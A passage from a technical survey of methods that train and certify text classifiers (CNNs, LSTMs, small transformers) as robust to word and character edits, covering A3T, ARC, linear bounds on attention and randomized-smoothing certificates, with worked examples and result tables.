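The user makes the choice in the first step, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. In their experiments, they enclosed the two substitution rules (synonyms and neighbouring keys) and searched the other five, including the rule that swaps adjacent characters, even though that swap preserves length.

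### Results on news items and film reviews

The experiments used convolutional networks trained on AG News and on SST2, the two-label version of the film-review sentences. One version of A3T used HotFlip for the search, and the other searched the strings explicitly. Both were compared with normal training, training on random permitted strings, and training on strings that HotFlip found under all the rules. The table gives exhaustive accuracy. Each rule had a budget of two, except in the last three rows, where the budget was one.

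| Data and rules | Normal | Random | HotFlip | A3T (HotFlip) | A3T (search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News characters: swap, neighbouring key | 60.1 | 68.2 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| AG News characters: delete, neighbouring key | 62.5 | 69.4 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| AG News characters: insert, neighbouring key | 59.0 | 69.7 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| SST2 words: delete stop word, synonym | 64.4 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
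| SST2 words: duplicate, synonym | 47.9 | 49.7 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 62.7 |
| SST2 words: all three | 42.4 | 46.2 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 59.8 |
| SST2 characters: swap, neighbouring key | 23.0 | 28.2 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 48.7 |
| SST2 characters: delete, neighbouring key | 25.8 | 29.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 | 44.8 |
| SST2 characters: insert, neighbouring key | 24.4 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 44.7 | 55.2 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the explicit-search version raised exhaustive accuracy by an average of 20.3 points over normal training and 6.7 points over HotFlip training. The gains over HotFlip training were two to four points on AG News and reached 21.8 points for insertions in film reviews.

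Some of that improvement must come from the better search, not the hull. The version that also uses HotFlip is a fairer test of the hull, and its average gain over HotFlip training is only 2.4 points. For deleted characters in film reviews, it did 5.1 points worse than HotFlip training. There is no result for an explicit search over all the rules, which would show how much the hull adds to a good search.

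The effect on ordinary accuracy also varied. With the explicit search, accuracy on AG News stayed within one percentage point of normal training. On SST2, it fell from 82.4% to between 77.7% and 79.9% for words, and from 77.0% to between 70.2% and 72.5% for characters.

Swaps and neighbouring keys both preserve length, so for this one pair of rules Zhang and colleagues could also train with the hull alone. On AG News, this gave an exhaustive accuracy of 86.9%, about the same as A3T. On SST2 characters, exhaustive accuracy was 47.0% and ordinary accuracy was 58.8%, which is poor given that guessing gets about 50%.

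In the 2020 paper's table, the 47.0% is higher than the 35.2% for the HotFlip version of A3T and slightly lower than the 48.7% for the explicit-search version. The paper nevertheless describes it as much lower than A3T's results. The 48.7% is also doubtful. The paper prints it as a gain of 15.7 points over 23.0%, when the difference is 25.7, and the reported averages of 20.3 and 6.7 are correct only if the true figure is 38.7%. (With 48.7%, they would be 21.4 and 7.8.) If it is 38.7%, the hull alone produced a more robust network than either version of A3T. The main argument against using the hull alone here is its ordinary accuracy, which was more than eleven points below that of both versions.

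### Training without a certificate

A3T trains networks but does not certify them, as Zhang states in his thesis. Its search can miss harmful strings, so Zhang and colleagues had to measure robustness by enumeration when a specification included deletions or insertions.

In principle, the same division of the rules could produce certificates if the search were exhaustive. A checker would list every string that the searched rules can produce and build a hull around each one for the other rules. Together, these hulls would cover all of S(x). For the 56-token text with up to four deleted stop words and up to two synonym substitutions, the checker would process at most 562 hulls instead of 68,002 strings. But the number of hulls grows quickly with the budgets of the searched rules. The network would also need an affine first layer, and the bounds would have to be tight enough to certify anything.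 ARC, the 2021 checker of Zhang and colleagues, avoids listing the deletions.

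## Checking insertions and deletions in recurrent networks

The convex hull fails on deletions because it ties each edit to a fixed position, and a deletion shifts every later symbol. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, does not need fixed positions. It starts from a state h0 (a list of zeros) and reads the text one symbol at a time, computing each new state from the current symbol and the previous state. In the simplest design, the remaining layers receive only the final state.

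The network's state after "to the" is the same whether "movie" or "film" comes next, so a checker can compute it once for all strings that begin this way. ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification) relies on this. A 2020 method by Xu and colleagues had already used the idea for word substitutions, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to all rules with fixed lengths.

### Sets of states

ARC must identify which strings share a beginning without listing them, so it sorts the network's possible states into sets. Let H(i, j, c) be the set of states that the network can be in after reading i symbols of edited text produced from the first j symbols of the original, with exactly c_k edits from each rule k. The set H(0, 0, 0) contains only h0.

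Every other set follows from earlier ones, because there are only two things that can have happened to the last original symbol, x_j:

- It is unchanged. The checker takes each state in H(i − 1, j − 1, c) and lets the network read x_j.
- It belongs to a substring that rule k replaced. If the rule matches s_k symbols and returns t_k symbols, the checker takes each state in H(i − t_k, j − s_k, c − 1_k), where c − 1_k means one use fewer of rule k, and lets the network read each possible replacement.

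As a formula, with a = j − s_k + 1 and k running over the rules that match x_a … x_j and have c_k ≥ 1:

H(i, j, c) = {LSTM(x_j, h) : h ∈ H(i − 1, j − 1, c)} ∪ ⋃_k {LSTM(z, h) : z ∈ f_k(x_a … x_j), h ∈ H(i − t_k, j − s_k, c − 1_k)}.

Reading the empty string leaves the state as it was, so a deletion simply copies states from one set to another.

This example reuses "to the movie", with at most one deletion of "to" or "the" and at most one replacement of "movie" by "film" or "movies". It replaces the LSTM with a toy network to keep the numbers small. The network's new state is half its old state plus the value of the word. The values are 2 for "to", 4 for "the", 8 for "movie", 9 for "movies" and 10 for "film".

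| j | Edits so far | i | Edited text | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | to | 2 |
| 1 | deletion | 0 | (empty) | 0 |
| 2 | none | 2 | to the | 5 |
| 2 | deletion | 1 | the; to | 4, 2 |
| 3 | none | 3 | to the movie | 10.5 |
| 3 | deletion | 2 | the movie; to movie | 10, 9 |
| 3 | replacement | 3 | to the film; to the movies | 12.5, 11.5 |
| 3 | both | 2 | the film; to film; the movies; to movies | 12, 11, 11, 10 |

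The fourth row uses both cases. If "to" has already been deleted, the network reads "the" from state 0 and reaches state 4. If "to" has not been deleted, the checker deletes "the" and keeps state 2. The last four rows together contain the final states of all nine strings in S(x).

Reading the nine strings separately takes 21 steps of the network, and the shared beginnings reduce this to 12. But the last four sets still have one entry for each string, so with larger budgets they would become too big to store.

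### Replacing the sets with intervals

ARC therefore keeps only an interval for each number in the state. In the toy example, the states 4 and 2 become [2, 4], and "film" and "movies" become [9, 10]. Reading the input [9, 10] from the state [2, 4] gives [1, 2] + [9, 10] = [10, 12], which covers the four strings with both edits in one step. The calculation now takes seven steps. The four final intervals are [10.5, 10.5], [9, 10], [11.5, 12.5] and [10, 12]. The smallest interval that contains them all is [9, 12.5], and its endpoints are exactly the lowest and highest states in the table.

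Merging intervals in this way is called a join, and it usually loses information. In an example of Zhang and colleagues, the join of [1, 2] and [10, 12] is [1, 12], which includes numbers like 5 that neither interval contains. Suppose the network then computes

ReLU(3 − h) + ReLU(h − 9)

from its state h and calls the review positive if the result is above 0.5. On [1, 2] the result lies in [1, 2], and on [10, 12] it lies in [1, 3], so the label is positive in both cases. On [1, 12], interval arithmetic gives [0, 5], and the checker cannot certify the input. A more exact calculation would not help, because the result at h = 5 really is 0.

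The recurrence needs joins to keep the number of intervals small. ARC also joins all the final boxes into one, which seems avoidable. Two rules with a budget of two each give only nine final boxes, and a checker could pass each box through the remaining layers separately.

### Soundness and cost

Let F be the set of final states that the network reaches on the strings in S(x), and let F̂ be the box that ARC computes. The soundness theorem states that F ⊆ F̂. The proof uses induction on i, j and the edit counts to show that the recurrence produces exactly the states in F. Replacing sets by intervals, joining them and running the LSTM on intervals can add states but never remove any. So if every state in F̂ leads to the correct label, the network classifies every string in S(x) correctly.

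Most of the sets are empty, which keeps the cost low. Each use of rule k changes the length of the text by t_k − s_k, so

i = j + Σ c_k (t_k − s_k).

Together, j and the edit counts determine i. For example, after two deletions, i equals j − 2. Zhang and colleagues report that a text of length m requires O(m · n · δ1 ⋯ δn) evaluations of the LSTM cell, where the factor n comes from trying each rule at each set.

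That product of budgets is too small, because a rule with budget δ can be used anywhere from 0 to δ times, which gives δ + 1 possibilities. For the film-review specification, the product is 2, but ARC has to distinguish 48 combinations. If the product is replaced with (δ1 + 1) ⋯ (δn + 1), the bound also holds as the number of rules grows.

ARC still needs far less computation. If x has twenty different words with one synonym each, and up to two duplications and two substitutions are allowed, S(x) has 36,711 members. Running the network on all of them takes about 800,000 cell evaluations. ARC needs at most 540, though each takes about twice as much computation because the checker computes a lower and an upper bound.

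### What the rules must not do

The recurrence works because the language limits how edits interact. Edits cannot overlap, so x_j belongs to at most one edit and the two cases cover every string. Each rule is matched against the original text, so all the matches can be found before the checker starts.

If rules could act on each other's output, the checker would also have to store that output. For example, a rule might turn "very" into "very very" and then act on the new words. A box of states does not record which words led to it, so the checker could not use the box to determine whether the rule matches again. Conditions on the grammar of the whole edited sentence cause the same problem.

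An LSTM cell does not take the position i as an input, so the same calculation could index its sets by j and the edit counts alone. A rule could then have outputs of different lengths, which the 2021 definition forbids. For example, it could replace "movie" with either "film" or "motion picture".

Some LSTMs average their states over the whole text or apply attention to them instead of using only the last one. For these, ARC also needs the states partway through an edit. If a rule turns "to the" into "the to", the network passes through the state for "the" before the swap is complete, and no set H contains that state. Zhang and colleagues define larger sets that include these partial edits, which take more computation as the longest replacement gets longer.

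### Results on film reviews

In the 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained small LSTMs on SST2. They added the loss on ARC's box to the ordinary loss, and gradually increased the added loss's weight and the size of the synonym sets. For stop-word deletions and synonym substitutions, this raised certified accuracy from 4.6% to 72.5% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points.

They also trained Tree-LSTMs on the five-label version of the data. Because the checker must divide the edits between the two children of each node, the amount of computation grows with the square of the product of the budgets. Each cell below gives exhaustive accuracy followed by certified accuracy, and every budget is two. The LSTM row for duplication and synonyms uses the corrected figures from Zhang's thesis.

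| Network and rules | Normal training | HotFlip training | ARC training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM; delete, synonym | 68.9 / 4.6 | 74.6 / 4.3 | 77.0 / 72.5 |
| LSTM; duplicate, synonym | 55.1 / 0.6 | 62.0 / 0.0 | 64.0 / 58.7 |
| LSTM; delete, duplicate | 65.2 / 1.2 | 68.7 / 0.0 | 74.6 / 69.4 |
| Tree-LSTM; delete, synonym | 33.8 / 4.1 | 38.4 / 1.6 | 41.9 / 30.9 |
| Tree-LSTM; duplicate, synonym | 17.9 / 0.0 | 29.0 / 0.0 | 37.6 / 17.1 |
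| Tree-LSTM; delete, duplicate | 25.7 / 0.0 | 32.1 / 0.0 | 40.0 / 19.2 |

For the LSTMs, ARC training improves on HotFlip training mainly in certified accuracy, which rises from almost nothing to more than half of the test set, while exhaustive accuracy rises by two to six points. ARC training also made the Tree-LSTMs more robust, but ARC could prove much less of that robustness, and their ordinary accuracy fell from 50.3% to about 46%. Their training also gave the bounds about a tenth of the weight used for the LSTMs (0.05 to 0.10, against 0.5 to 1.0), which may explain part of the wider gap between exhaustive and certified accuracy.

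Zhang and colleagues tested one LSTM on growing budgets. As the budget rose from one to five, certified accuracy fell from 63.7% to 41.7%, but attack accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 67.6%. The largest sets at a budget of five are too big to enumerate, so exhaustive accuracy can only be placed between 41.7% and 67.6%. Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average on one graphics processor.

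### Comparison with A3T

The 2021 paper reports that LSTMs trained with ARC are more robust than convolutional networks trained with the version of A3T that searches with HotFlip. Exhaustive accuracy is 77.0% for ARC and 70.2% for A3T on deletions and synonyms, and 64.0% and 57.7% on duplications and synonyms. The explicit-search version of A3T reached 71.2% and 62.7% in the 2020 experiments, which would reduce ARC's lead to 5.8 and 1.3 points.

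The networks differ as well. With normal training, the LSTM was already 4.5 points more robust than the convolutional network on the first pair of rules and 7.2 points more robust on the second. Over normal training, ARC gained 8.1 points on the first pair and 8.9 on the second, while A3T with explicit search gained 6.8 and 14.8. So the figures don't establish that ARC is the better way to train a robust network, although it has the clear advantage of being able to certify the result.

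A mixed method gives a cleaner comparison, because the network stays the same. Zhang and colleagues trained LSTMs with ARC's bounds for one rule and a full search over the other:

| Rules | Rules covered by the bounds | Ordinary | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, synonym | Delete only | 83.2 | 68.6 | 15.1 |
| Same | Synonym only | 81.4 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| Same | Both | 82.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
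| Duplicate, synonym | Duplicate only | 82.6 | 66.7 | 16.8 |
| Same | Synonym only | 83.0 | 65.4 | 54.2 |
| Same | Both | 80.2 | 64.0 | 58.7 |

For duplications and synonyms, both mixed versions produced more accurate and more robust networks than full ARC training, although ARC could certify fewer inputs for them. Training against loose bounds can apparently make networks somewhat less robust in practice. Synonyms also seem to be the main obstacle to certification here. In the table, certified accuracy stayed below 17% when training left out the bounds for synonyms, but leaving out those for the other rule lowered it by only a few points. A synonym may have an embedding far from the original word's, whereas deletions and duplications introduce no new words.

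### Why robust networks fail certification

The gap between robustness and proof is widest in an experiment on synonyms in long IMDB reviews. Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with Jia and colleagues' training method and with ASCC, a method that trains against harmful points inside a convex hull around the synonyms but does not produce certificates. With a budget of two, the results were:

| Training | Ordinary | Exhaustive | Certified by ARC |
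|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 76.8 | 68.3 | 64.8 |
| ASCC | 82.8 | 80.8 | 0.0 |
| ARC | 86.3 | 78.2 | 71.0 |

The ASCC network is the most robust of the three, and ARC cannot certify a single review for it. (Jia and colleagues' method trains for any number of substitutions, so it faced a harder task than the test required.)

The failure occurs because each step of the LSTM starts from the box that the previous step produced, so errors build up. Over twenty words, intervals that widen by 20% at each step become 38 times as wide, while intervals that narrow by 10% at each step shrink to 12% of their original width. Ordinary training does not limit this growth, because its loss depends only on the states that real strings produce. A network can therefore behave well on every string in S(x) and still have boxes that grow until they are useless. Training with the bounds penalises wide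 boxes directly.

The LSTM cell makes the problem worse by multiplying values that depend on the same inputs. Suppose one value is g and the other is 1 − g, with g between 0.2 and 0.8. Their product lies between 0.16 and 0.25. Interval arithmetic treats the two as independent and gives [0.04, 0.64], a range almost seven times as wide. *STR-Cert* (2024), which certifies networks that read text in images, attributes its weaker results on LSTMs to the same multiplications. The share of inputs it could certify for two LSTM-based models dropped sharply once the predicted text was longer than nine characters.

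Certification can still succeed over a long chain of steps. Jia and colleagues built a toy task in which an LSTM reads three to ten words and must predict whether the first and last are the same. An attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After training with bounds, the LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy. It had evidently learned to retain the first word until the end while keeping the changes in the middle from widening the relevant intervals. It needed a larger state than usual, and several epochs of ordinary training before the training with bounds.

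Tighter bounds can also help with networks that weren't trained for certification. POPQORN, an earlier method for recurrent networks, certifies balls of embeddings instead of sets of strings. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with POPQORN on 100 sentences with up to three synonyms, and set the ball's radius to the largest distance between a word and its synonyms.

| | ARC | POPQORN |
|---|---|---|
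| Time per sentence | 0.17 seconds | 12.7 minutes |
| Certified, normal training | 5% | 28% |
| Certified, ARC training | 67% | 22% |
| Crashed, normal training | 0% | 1% |
| Crashed, ARC training | 0% | 45% |

ARC was about 4,500 times as fast, but POPQORN certified far more inputs on the normally trained network. The crashes partly explain its low figure on the other network. The 28% may overstate POPQORN's strength. According to *RNN-Guard* (2023), POPQORN was designed for attacks that change a single step of the input, and the 2021 paper does not explain how the comparison handled three changed words at once.

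A later method, Cert-RNN, replaces intervals with zonotopes, shapes that can represent how several values vary together. With zonotopes, for example, one can show that x − x is always zero. Goyal and colleagues credit Cert-RNN with overcoming POPQORN's limits. Zhang and colleagues note that ARC could use zonotopes too, since its recurrence does not depend on intervals. Joins would then be harder, because there is generally no single smallest zonotope that contains two given zonotopes.

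### Extensions

ARC handles a Bi-LSTM by reversing the text and the rules for the backward LSTM. Against deletions and synonym substitutions, ARC training raised the certified accuracy of a Bi-LSTM from 8.2% to 70.9% and its exhaustive accuracy from 68.0% to 77.5%. Ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 83.5%.

In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) present ARC-Tran, the most direct successor to ARC. It applies the same recurrence to a transformer in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The index i, a word's position in the edited text, is essential here because a transformer adds a position vector to each word's embedding. When "to" is deleted from "to the", for example, "the" must receive the vector for position one. ARC's sets already record both i and j, the position in the original text,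 so the checker can add the correct position vector to each word's embedding.

Attention also uses all the earlier words at once, while ARC keeps only a single state, so Zhang and colleagues compute the attention average one word at a time, as a recurrent network would. On SST2 with two duplications and two synonyms, training with the bounds raised certified accuracy from 9.1% to 64.8% and exhaustive accuracy from 63.3% to 72.7%. Both final figures were higher than for the LSTM with the same rules, although ordinary accuracy was about a point lower, at 79.2%. HotFlip training reached an exhaustive accuracy of 71.2%, so here too the main gain was in certified accuracy.

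The prototype covers only these two rules and one layer, and it omits layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the values in a transformer. Reading word by word also prevents the parallel computation that makes transformers fast. In his thesis, Zhang argues that ARC cannot extend to transformers such as BERT, where each position also attends to later words, because there is no order in which the checker could build its sets.

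The edit-distance method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues covers insertions and deletions for convolutional networks rather than recurrent ones. On AG News, they certified 38.80% of inputs at edit distance one and 13.93% at distance two. Their specification is much broader than the ones in ARC's experiments, so these figures don't show which method has the tighter bounds.

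## Checking transformers and smoothed classifiers

Transformers have largely replaced LSTMs as text classifiers, but ARC-Tran handles only the simplest transformers, which have one layer that processes text from left to right. For deeper transformers, some researchers bound every operation in the network. This gives proofs, but only for small models and almost only for substitutions. Others replace the classifier's single prediction with a vote over its predictions on randomly edited copies of the text. Voting works with any network and can cover insertions and deletions, but its certificates are statistical.

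### Why attention is hard to bound

In an attention layer, each position computes a query, a key and a value from its own vector. The score s_j of position j is the dot product of the current position's query and j's key. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values v_j:

output = Σ e^(s_j) v_j / Σ e^(s_j).

A convolution multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, because a changed word can alter queries, keys and values. This happens first in the scores and again in the average. Every output also depends on every position, so the number of dependencies to track grows with the square of the text's length. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification method for these networks. The method avoids most of the work of tracking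 dependencies by expressing the bounds at attention layers directly in terms of the few words that may change. On small models, this cut the computing time from between 140 and 181 seconds to about 25.

Insertions are harder to check. A word added at the start of a twenty-word sentence gives all twenty words new position vectors and adds a term to every average. If a checker enclosed the edited texts by letting each position hold either its original word or the one before it, the first twenty positions could combine in about a million ways, nearly all of them garbled.

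In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that attention is hard to check because of the product of query and key, rather than because of softmax. For one attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel), finding the worst output is NP-hard when the tokens vary within boxes, even with two tokens. If each position has a finite list of permitted words instead, the exact worst case is easy to compute.

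To see why, fix the word at the query position and repeat the calculation for each word allowed there. Every word w that may stand at another position then has a known score s(w) and a known value h(w), where h is the one number to be bounded. The head's output can exceed a threshold t exactly when

Σ_j max_w e^(s(w)) (h(w) − t) > 0,

and each position can maximise its own term without regard to the others. Trying different thresholds narrows down the largest output. The list is therefore easier to check than the box around it, although boxes exist to make checking easier. But this helps only in the first layer. Its outputs depend on combinations of choices, so the second layer no longer receives a short list for each position.

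### Linear bounds

Shi and colleagues bound each value from below and above by linear functions of the embeddings that may change, which keeps some of the relationships that intervals lose. For a product xy with x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], the functions follow from two inequalities:

- (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ cx + ay − ac.
- (x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0 gives xy ≤ dx + ay − ad.

For the earlier product g(1 − g), with g between 0.2 and 0.8, the true range is [0.16, 0.25], and interval arithmetic gives [0.04, 0.64]. The first formula gives a lower bound of 0.2g + 0.2(1 − g) − 0.04 = 0.16, which is exact. The second gives an upper bound of 0.6g + 0.04, which is at most 0.52.

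Another valid upper bound is cx + by − bc, which here equals 0.64 − 0.6g and also reaches 0.52. But the average of the two upper bounds is 0.34 for every g. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) therefore searches for the best mixture at each product in the network, using the kind of optimisation used to train networks.

Shi and colleagues tested their bounds on sentiment classifiers with up to three layers. They let the embedding of one word move within a ball and looked for the largest radius they could certify. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary at that position and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. These are averages over ten sentences per dataset, with ordinary Euclidean distance:

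| Layers | SST, certified radius | SST, nearest harmful word | Yelp, certified radius | Yelp, nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Interval bounds did far worse than the linear bounds, certifying an average radius of less than a billionth for the three-layer SST network. The linear bounds also loosen with depth. On Yelp, a collection of business reviews, they cover 48% of the distance to the nearest harmful word with one layer and 7% with three.

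The specification in this experiment is a ball of vectors, and most points in the ball don't correspond to any word. When only one word can be replaced, robustness over strings can be checked by trying every word, without any bounds. Bounds become useful when several words can change at once, and Shi and colleagues allowed at most two to change.

### Adding a budget for synonyms

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu et al., 2020) brought linear bounds closer to a specification language. Its method derives the bounds automatically for any network written as a graph of operations, much as standard software derives gradients. It also accepts input sets other than balls, including those defined by synonym substitutions.

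The final linear bound on the margin (the correct label's score minus a rival's) is a constant plus one contribution from each word. Let c_i be the contribution of the original i-th word and c′_i the lowest contribution among its synonyms. If B(i, j) is the lowest total for the first i words with j substitutions, then

B(i, j) = min{B(i − 1, j) + c_i, B(i − 1, j − 1) + c′_i}.

Suppose the constant is −0.3 and three words contribute 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Their worst synonyms contribute 0.1, −0.1 and 0.15. The bound on the margin is 0.6 for the original text, 0.2 with one substitution and −0.1 with two, so the checker certifies a budget of one but not two. Unlike the convex hull, this calculation does not multiply any change by the total budget. It is loose only because the linear bounds are loose.

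### How far the proofs reach

Later work has tightened the bounds on individual steps. Bonaert and colleagues' DeepT (2021) uses zonotopes to verify transformers against synonym substitutions. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) improves the bounds on softmax and tests them on a transformer that classifies film reviews, but leaves tighter bounds on the products to future work.

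The models remain small. In 2026, Liu and colleagues verified networks with up to six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained transformer with four. Each test let a single word vary within a ball. Their optimised bounds certified radii up to 3.6 times those of Shi and colleagues' method on six-layer networks and up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT, but made little difference with one layer. Even the larger gains may leave most of the gap between the certified radii and the nearest harmful word. The 2020 radii for three-layer Yelp networks averaged 2% of the distance to that word under the measure Liu and colleagues used, which adds up the changes in all coordinates.

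Both groups also simplified the networks by removing the variance from layer normalisation. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because the methods of the time could not bound it tightly.

An annual competition for verification tools also uses small models. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the transformer benchmark consists of two image classifiers, with two and three layers, which its proposers deliberately made shallow and narrow. The text benchmark uses small fully connected networks that take a single vector for a whole sentence. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, builds on the method of Xu and colleagues.

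Ataei's bounds apply to GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads. On every head they were tighter than standard linear bounds, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But each certificate covers only one head's output, not the model's answer. In ZonoGPT (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen propose a new abstraction for whole GPT models.

### Voting over random copies

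Randomized smoothing runs an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on many randomly edited copies of the text and returns the label with the most votes. This voting system is called the smoothed classifier, and checking its robustness doesn't require bounding the network. If two texts are similar, their random copies are also similar, so the vote shares cannot differ much. A large enough majority on x therefore guarantees that every nearby text gets the same label.

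*RS-Del* (2023) makes the copies only by deleting symbols, each independently and with the same probability. Its certificates still cover insertions and replacements, because they only require that texts close in edit distance produce copies with similar distributions. *CERT-ED* applies the same mechanism to the tokens of a text classifier.

Let p be the probability of deleting a token, and let μ(x) be the probability that the base classifier gives the correct label y to a random copy of x. A certificate for edit distance follows in five steps.

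1. Suppose z is x without one token. With probability p, a copy of x loses that token too, and it then has the same distribution as a copy of z. At worst, all of x's wrong votes come from these copies, so μ(z) ≥ 1 − (1 − μ(x))/p.
2. Suppose z is x with one extra token. With probability p, a copy of z loses the extra token and is distributed like a copy of x. Even if all other copies get the wrong label, μ(z) ≥ p · μ(x).
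3. A replacement is a deletion followed by an insertion. Combining the two bounds gives μ(z) ≥ μ(x) − (1 − p).
4. If the edits remove a tokens and add b tokens in total, repeating the first two steps gives μ(z) ≥ p^b · (1 − (1 − μ(x))/p^a).
5. As long as this bound is above one half, y wins the vote on z. For a given number of edits, replacements lower the bound the most. The certified radius is therefore the largest r for which μ(x) − 1 + p^r > 1/2.

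With p = 0.9 and μ(x) = 0.9, the bound is 0.556 after four replacements and 0.490 after five, so the radius is four. The vote withstands five insertions if the attacker can only insert tokens, and fifteen deletions if the attacker can only delete them.

Nobody can compute μ(x) exactly for a long text, because there are 2^n ways to delete tokens from a text of n tokens. *CERT-ED* therefore estimates it from random samples and uses a confidence bound. Suppose that 96% of 1,000 sampled copies receive the label y. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, subtracting 0.059 from the observed share gives a lower bound that exceeds μ(x) with probability at most 0.001. In this example, the lower bound is 0.901.

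The confidence level bounds the chance that sampling produces a false certificate for one input. At 99.9% confidence, up to one false certificate can be expected among a thousand certified inputs. The guarantee still covers every string within the radius. Statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts are weaker in this respect because they only bound how often a model fails.

### The price of deleting words

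Even a unanimous vote cannot give an unlimited radius, because p^r must stay above one half. A large radius requires a high deletion rate, which leaves the base classifier little to read:

| Deletion probability | Average tokens left out of 100 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 68 |

*RS-Del* reports only a minor loss of accuracy in its experiments, but short texts are harder. At a deletion rate of 0.9, about 12% of the copies of a twenty-word sentence are empty, compared with 59% for a five-word sentence. The base classifier's label for the empty string then wins the vote on every five-word sentence, which makes the smoothed classifier perfectly stable but useless on sentences of that length.

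*AdaptDel* (2025) responds by letting the deletion rate depend on the length of the text, and reports a better balance between accuracy and robustness over a wider range of inputs. This complicates the proof because an insertion or deletion changes the length, so x and z may have different deletion rates, and their copies no longer match exactly in the first two steps.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier on its own. To get the guarantee, one has to deploy the vote, which may take hundreds or thousands of runs for each text. The deployed vote uses only a sample, so if the majority is narrow, it can occasionally return a different label from the ideal vote that the certificate describes.

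### Which specifications a vote can cover

The argument depends only on how many tokens are removed and added, not on which rules made the edits. A specification with up to two stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions removes at most four tokens and adds at most two. With p and μ(x) at 0.9, the bound is 0.687, so the vote is robust under the whole specification. Unlike with the hull and ARC, the rules may also act on each other's output, provided the total number of edits stays small.

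The bound can even cover some grammatical rewriting. Changing "the critics praised the film" to "the film was praised by the critics" takes two replacements and two insertions. If the clause is in a long review with the same vote share, the bound is 0.575.

But smoothing treats every edit alike. The radius that covers this rewrite also covers adding "not" to the review, so the certified label can be wrong for some strings within that radius. *CERT-ED* presents its certificates as an advance over earlier methods because they cover insertion attacks such as CLARE. Yet readers in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues did little better than chance at recovering the original sentiment from texts altered by CLARE.

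The distance in *CERT-ED* counts token edits, so one typo can count as several. If a typo causes the tokenizer to produce three tokens instead of one, the change takes one replacement and two insertions, which a radius of two does not cover.

### Random synonyms and random order

Other kinds of random edit suit narrower specifications. SAFER (Ye et al., 2020) makes its copies by replacing words with random synonyms. If two interchangeable words have the same list of synonyms, replacing one with the other does not change the distribution of the copies or the vote. If the two lists are equally long and share 90% of their words, one substitution shifts the vote share by at most 0.1, and two shift it by at most 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A vote share above 0.69 is then enough to certify two substitutions.

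On IMDB reviews with up to two substitutions, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 86.7%, against 79.6% for ARC. The two figures are not directly comparable, because ARC's comes from a proof about a single LSTM, while SAFER's is a statistical certificate for a vote. SAFER can also use a stronger base network, because it never has to bound the network's operations. In the comparison with ASCC, ARC certified only 71.0% on the same dataset with the same budget, so the networks or the synonym lists must have differed. SAFER's lead over ARC is about the size of the gap between ARC's own two results.

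For large language models, *CluCERT* also uses smoothing. Its certificates cover substitutions but not insertions or deletions.

According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, Text-CRS (2024) extends smoothing to reordering, as well as synonym substitution, insertion and deletion. In a simple scheme for handling reordering, every copy shuffles the words within each block of ten. Two texts that differ only in the order within blocks then have identically distributed copies, so no such reordering can change the vote. But the base classifier can no longer distinguish "not good but funny" from "not funny but good".

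### A Lipschitz constant for edit distance

Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtain deterministic certificates for edit distance without enumerating strings or voting. They look for a Lipschitz constant, a number G such that one edit, anywhere in any text, changes the margin between two labels by at most G. Since k edits change the margin by at most kG, a margin of 2.6 and a constant of 1 certify a radius of two edits. Checking takes one run of the network on the original text to compute the margin.

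Their method, LipsLev, applies to convolutional networks that read characters. Such a network slides a window of fixed width along the text and adds up the results from all positions. An insertion moves every later character, but the windows that lie wholly before or after it produce the same results as before, and a sum does not depend on where those results occur. Only the windows around the edit matter. With one convolutional layer, the constant is a product of three factors:

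- the size of the difference between the two labels' output weights;
- the sum of the sizes of the weight vectors in the window;
- the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.

Ordinary training makes this constant too large to be useful. On film-review sentences, one such network had an accuracy of 87.2% and a constant of 129, and LipsLev could not certify any inputs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. LipsLev could then certify 7.2% of the inputs, but ordinary accuracy fell to 66.6%.

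The main experiment was repeated with three vector norms. For each dataset, the table shows results for the norm that gave the best Lipschitz certificates at distance one. The attack is Charmer, which searches for harmful character edits.

| Accuracy (%) | AG News | SST-2 | IMDB | Fake-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.80 | 69.69 | 74.57 | 98.00 |
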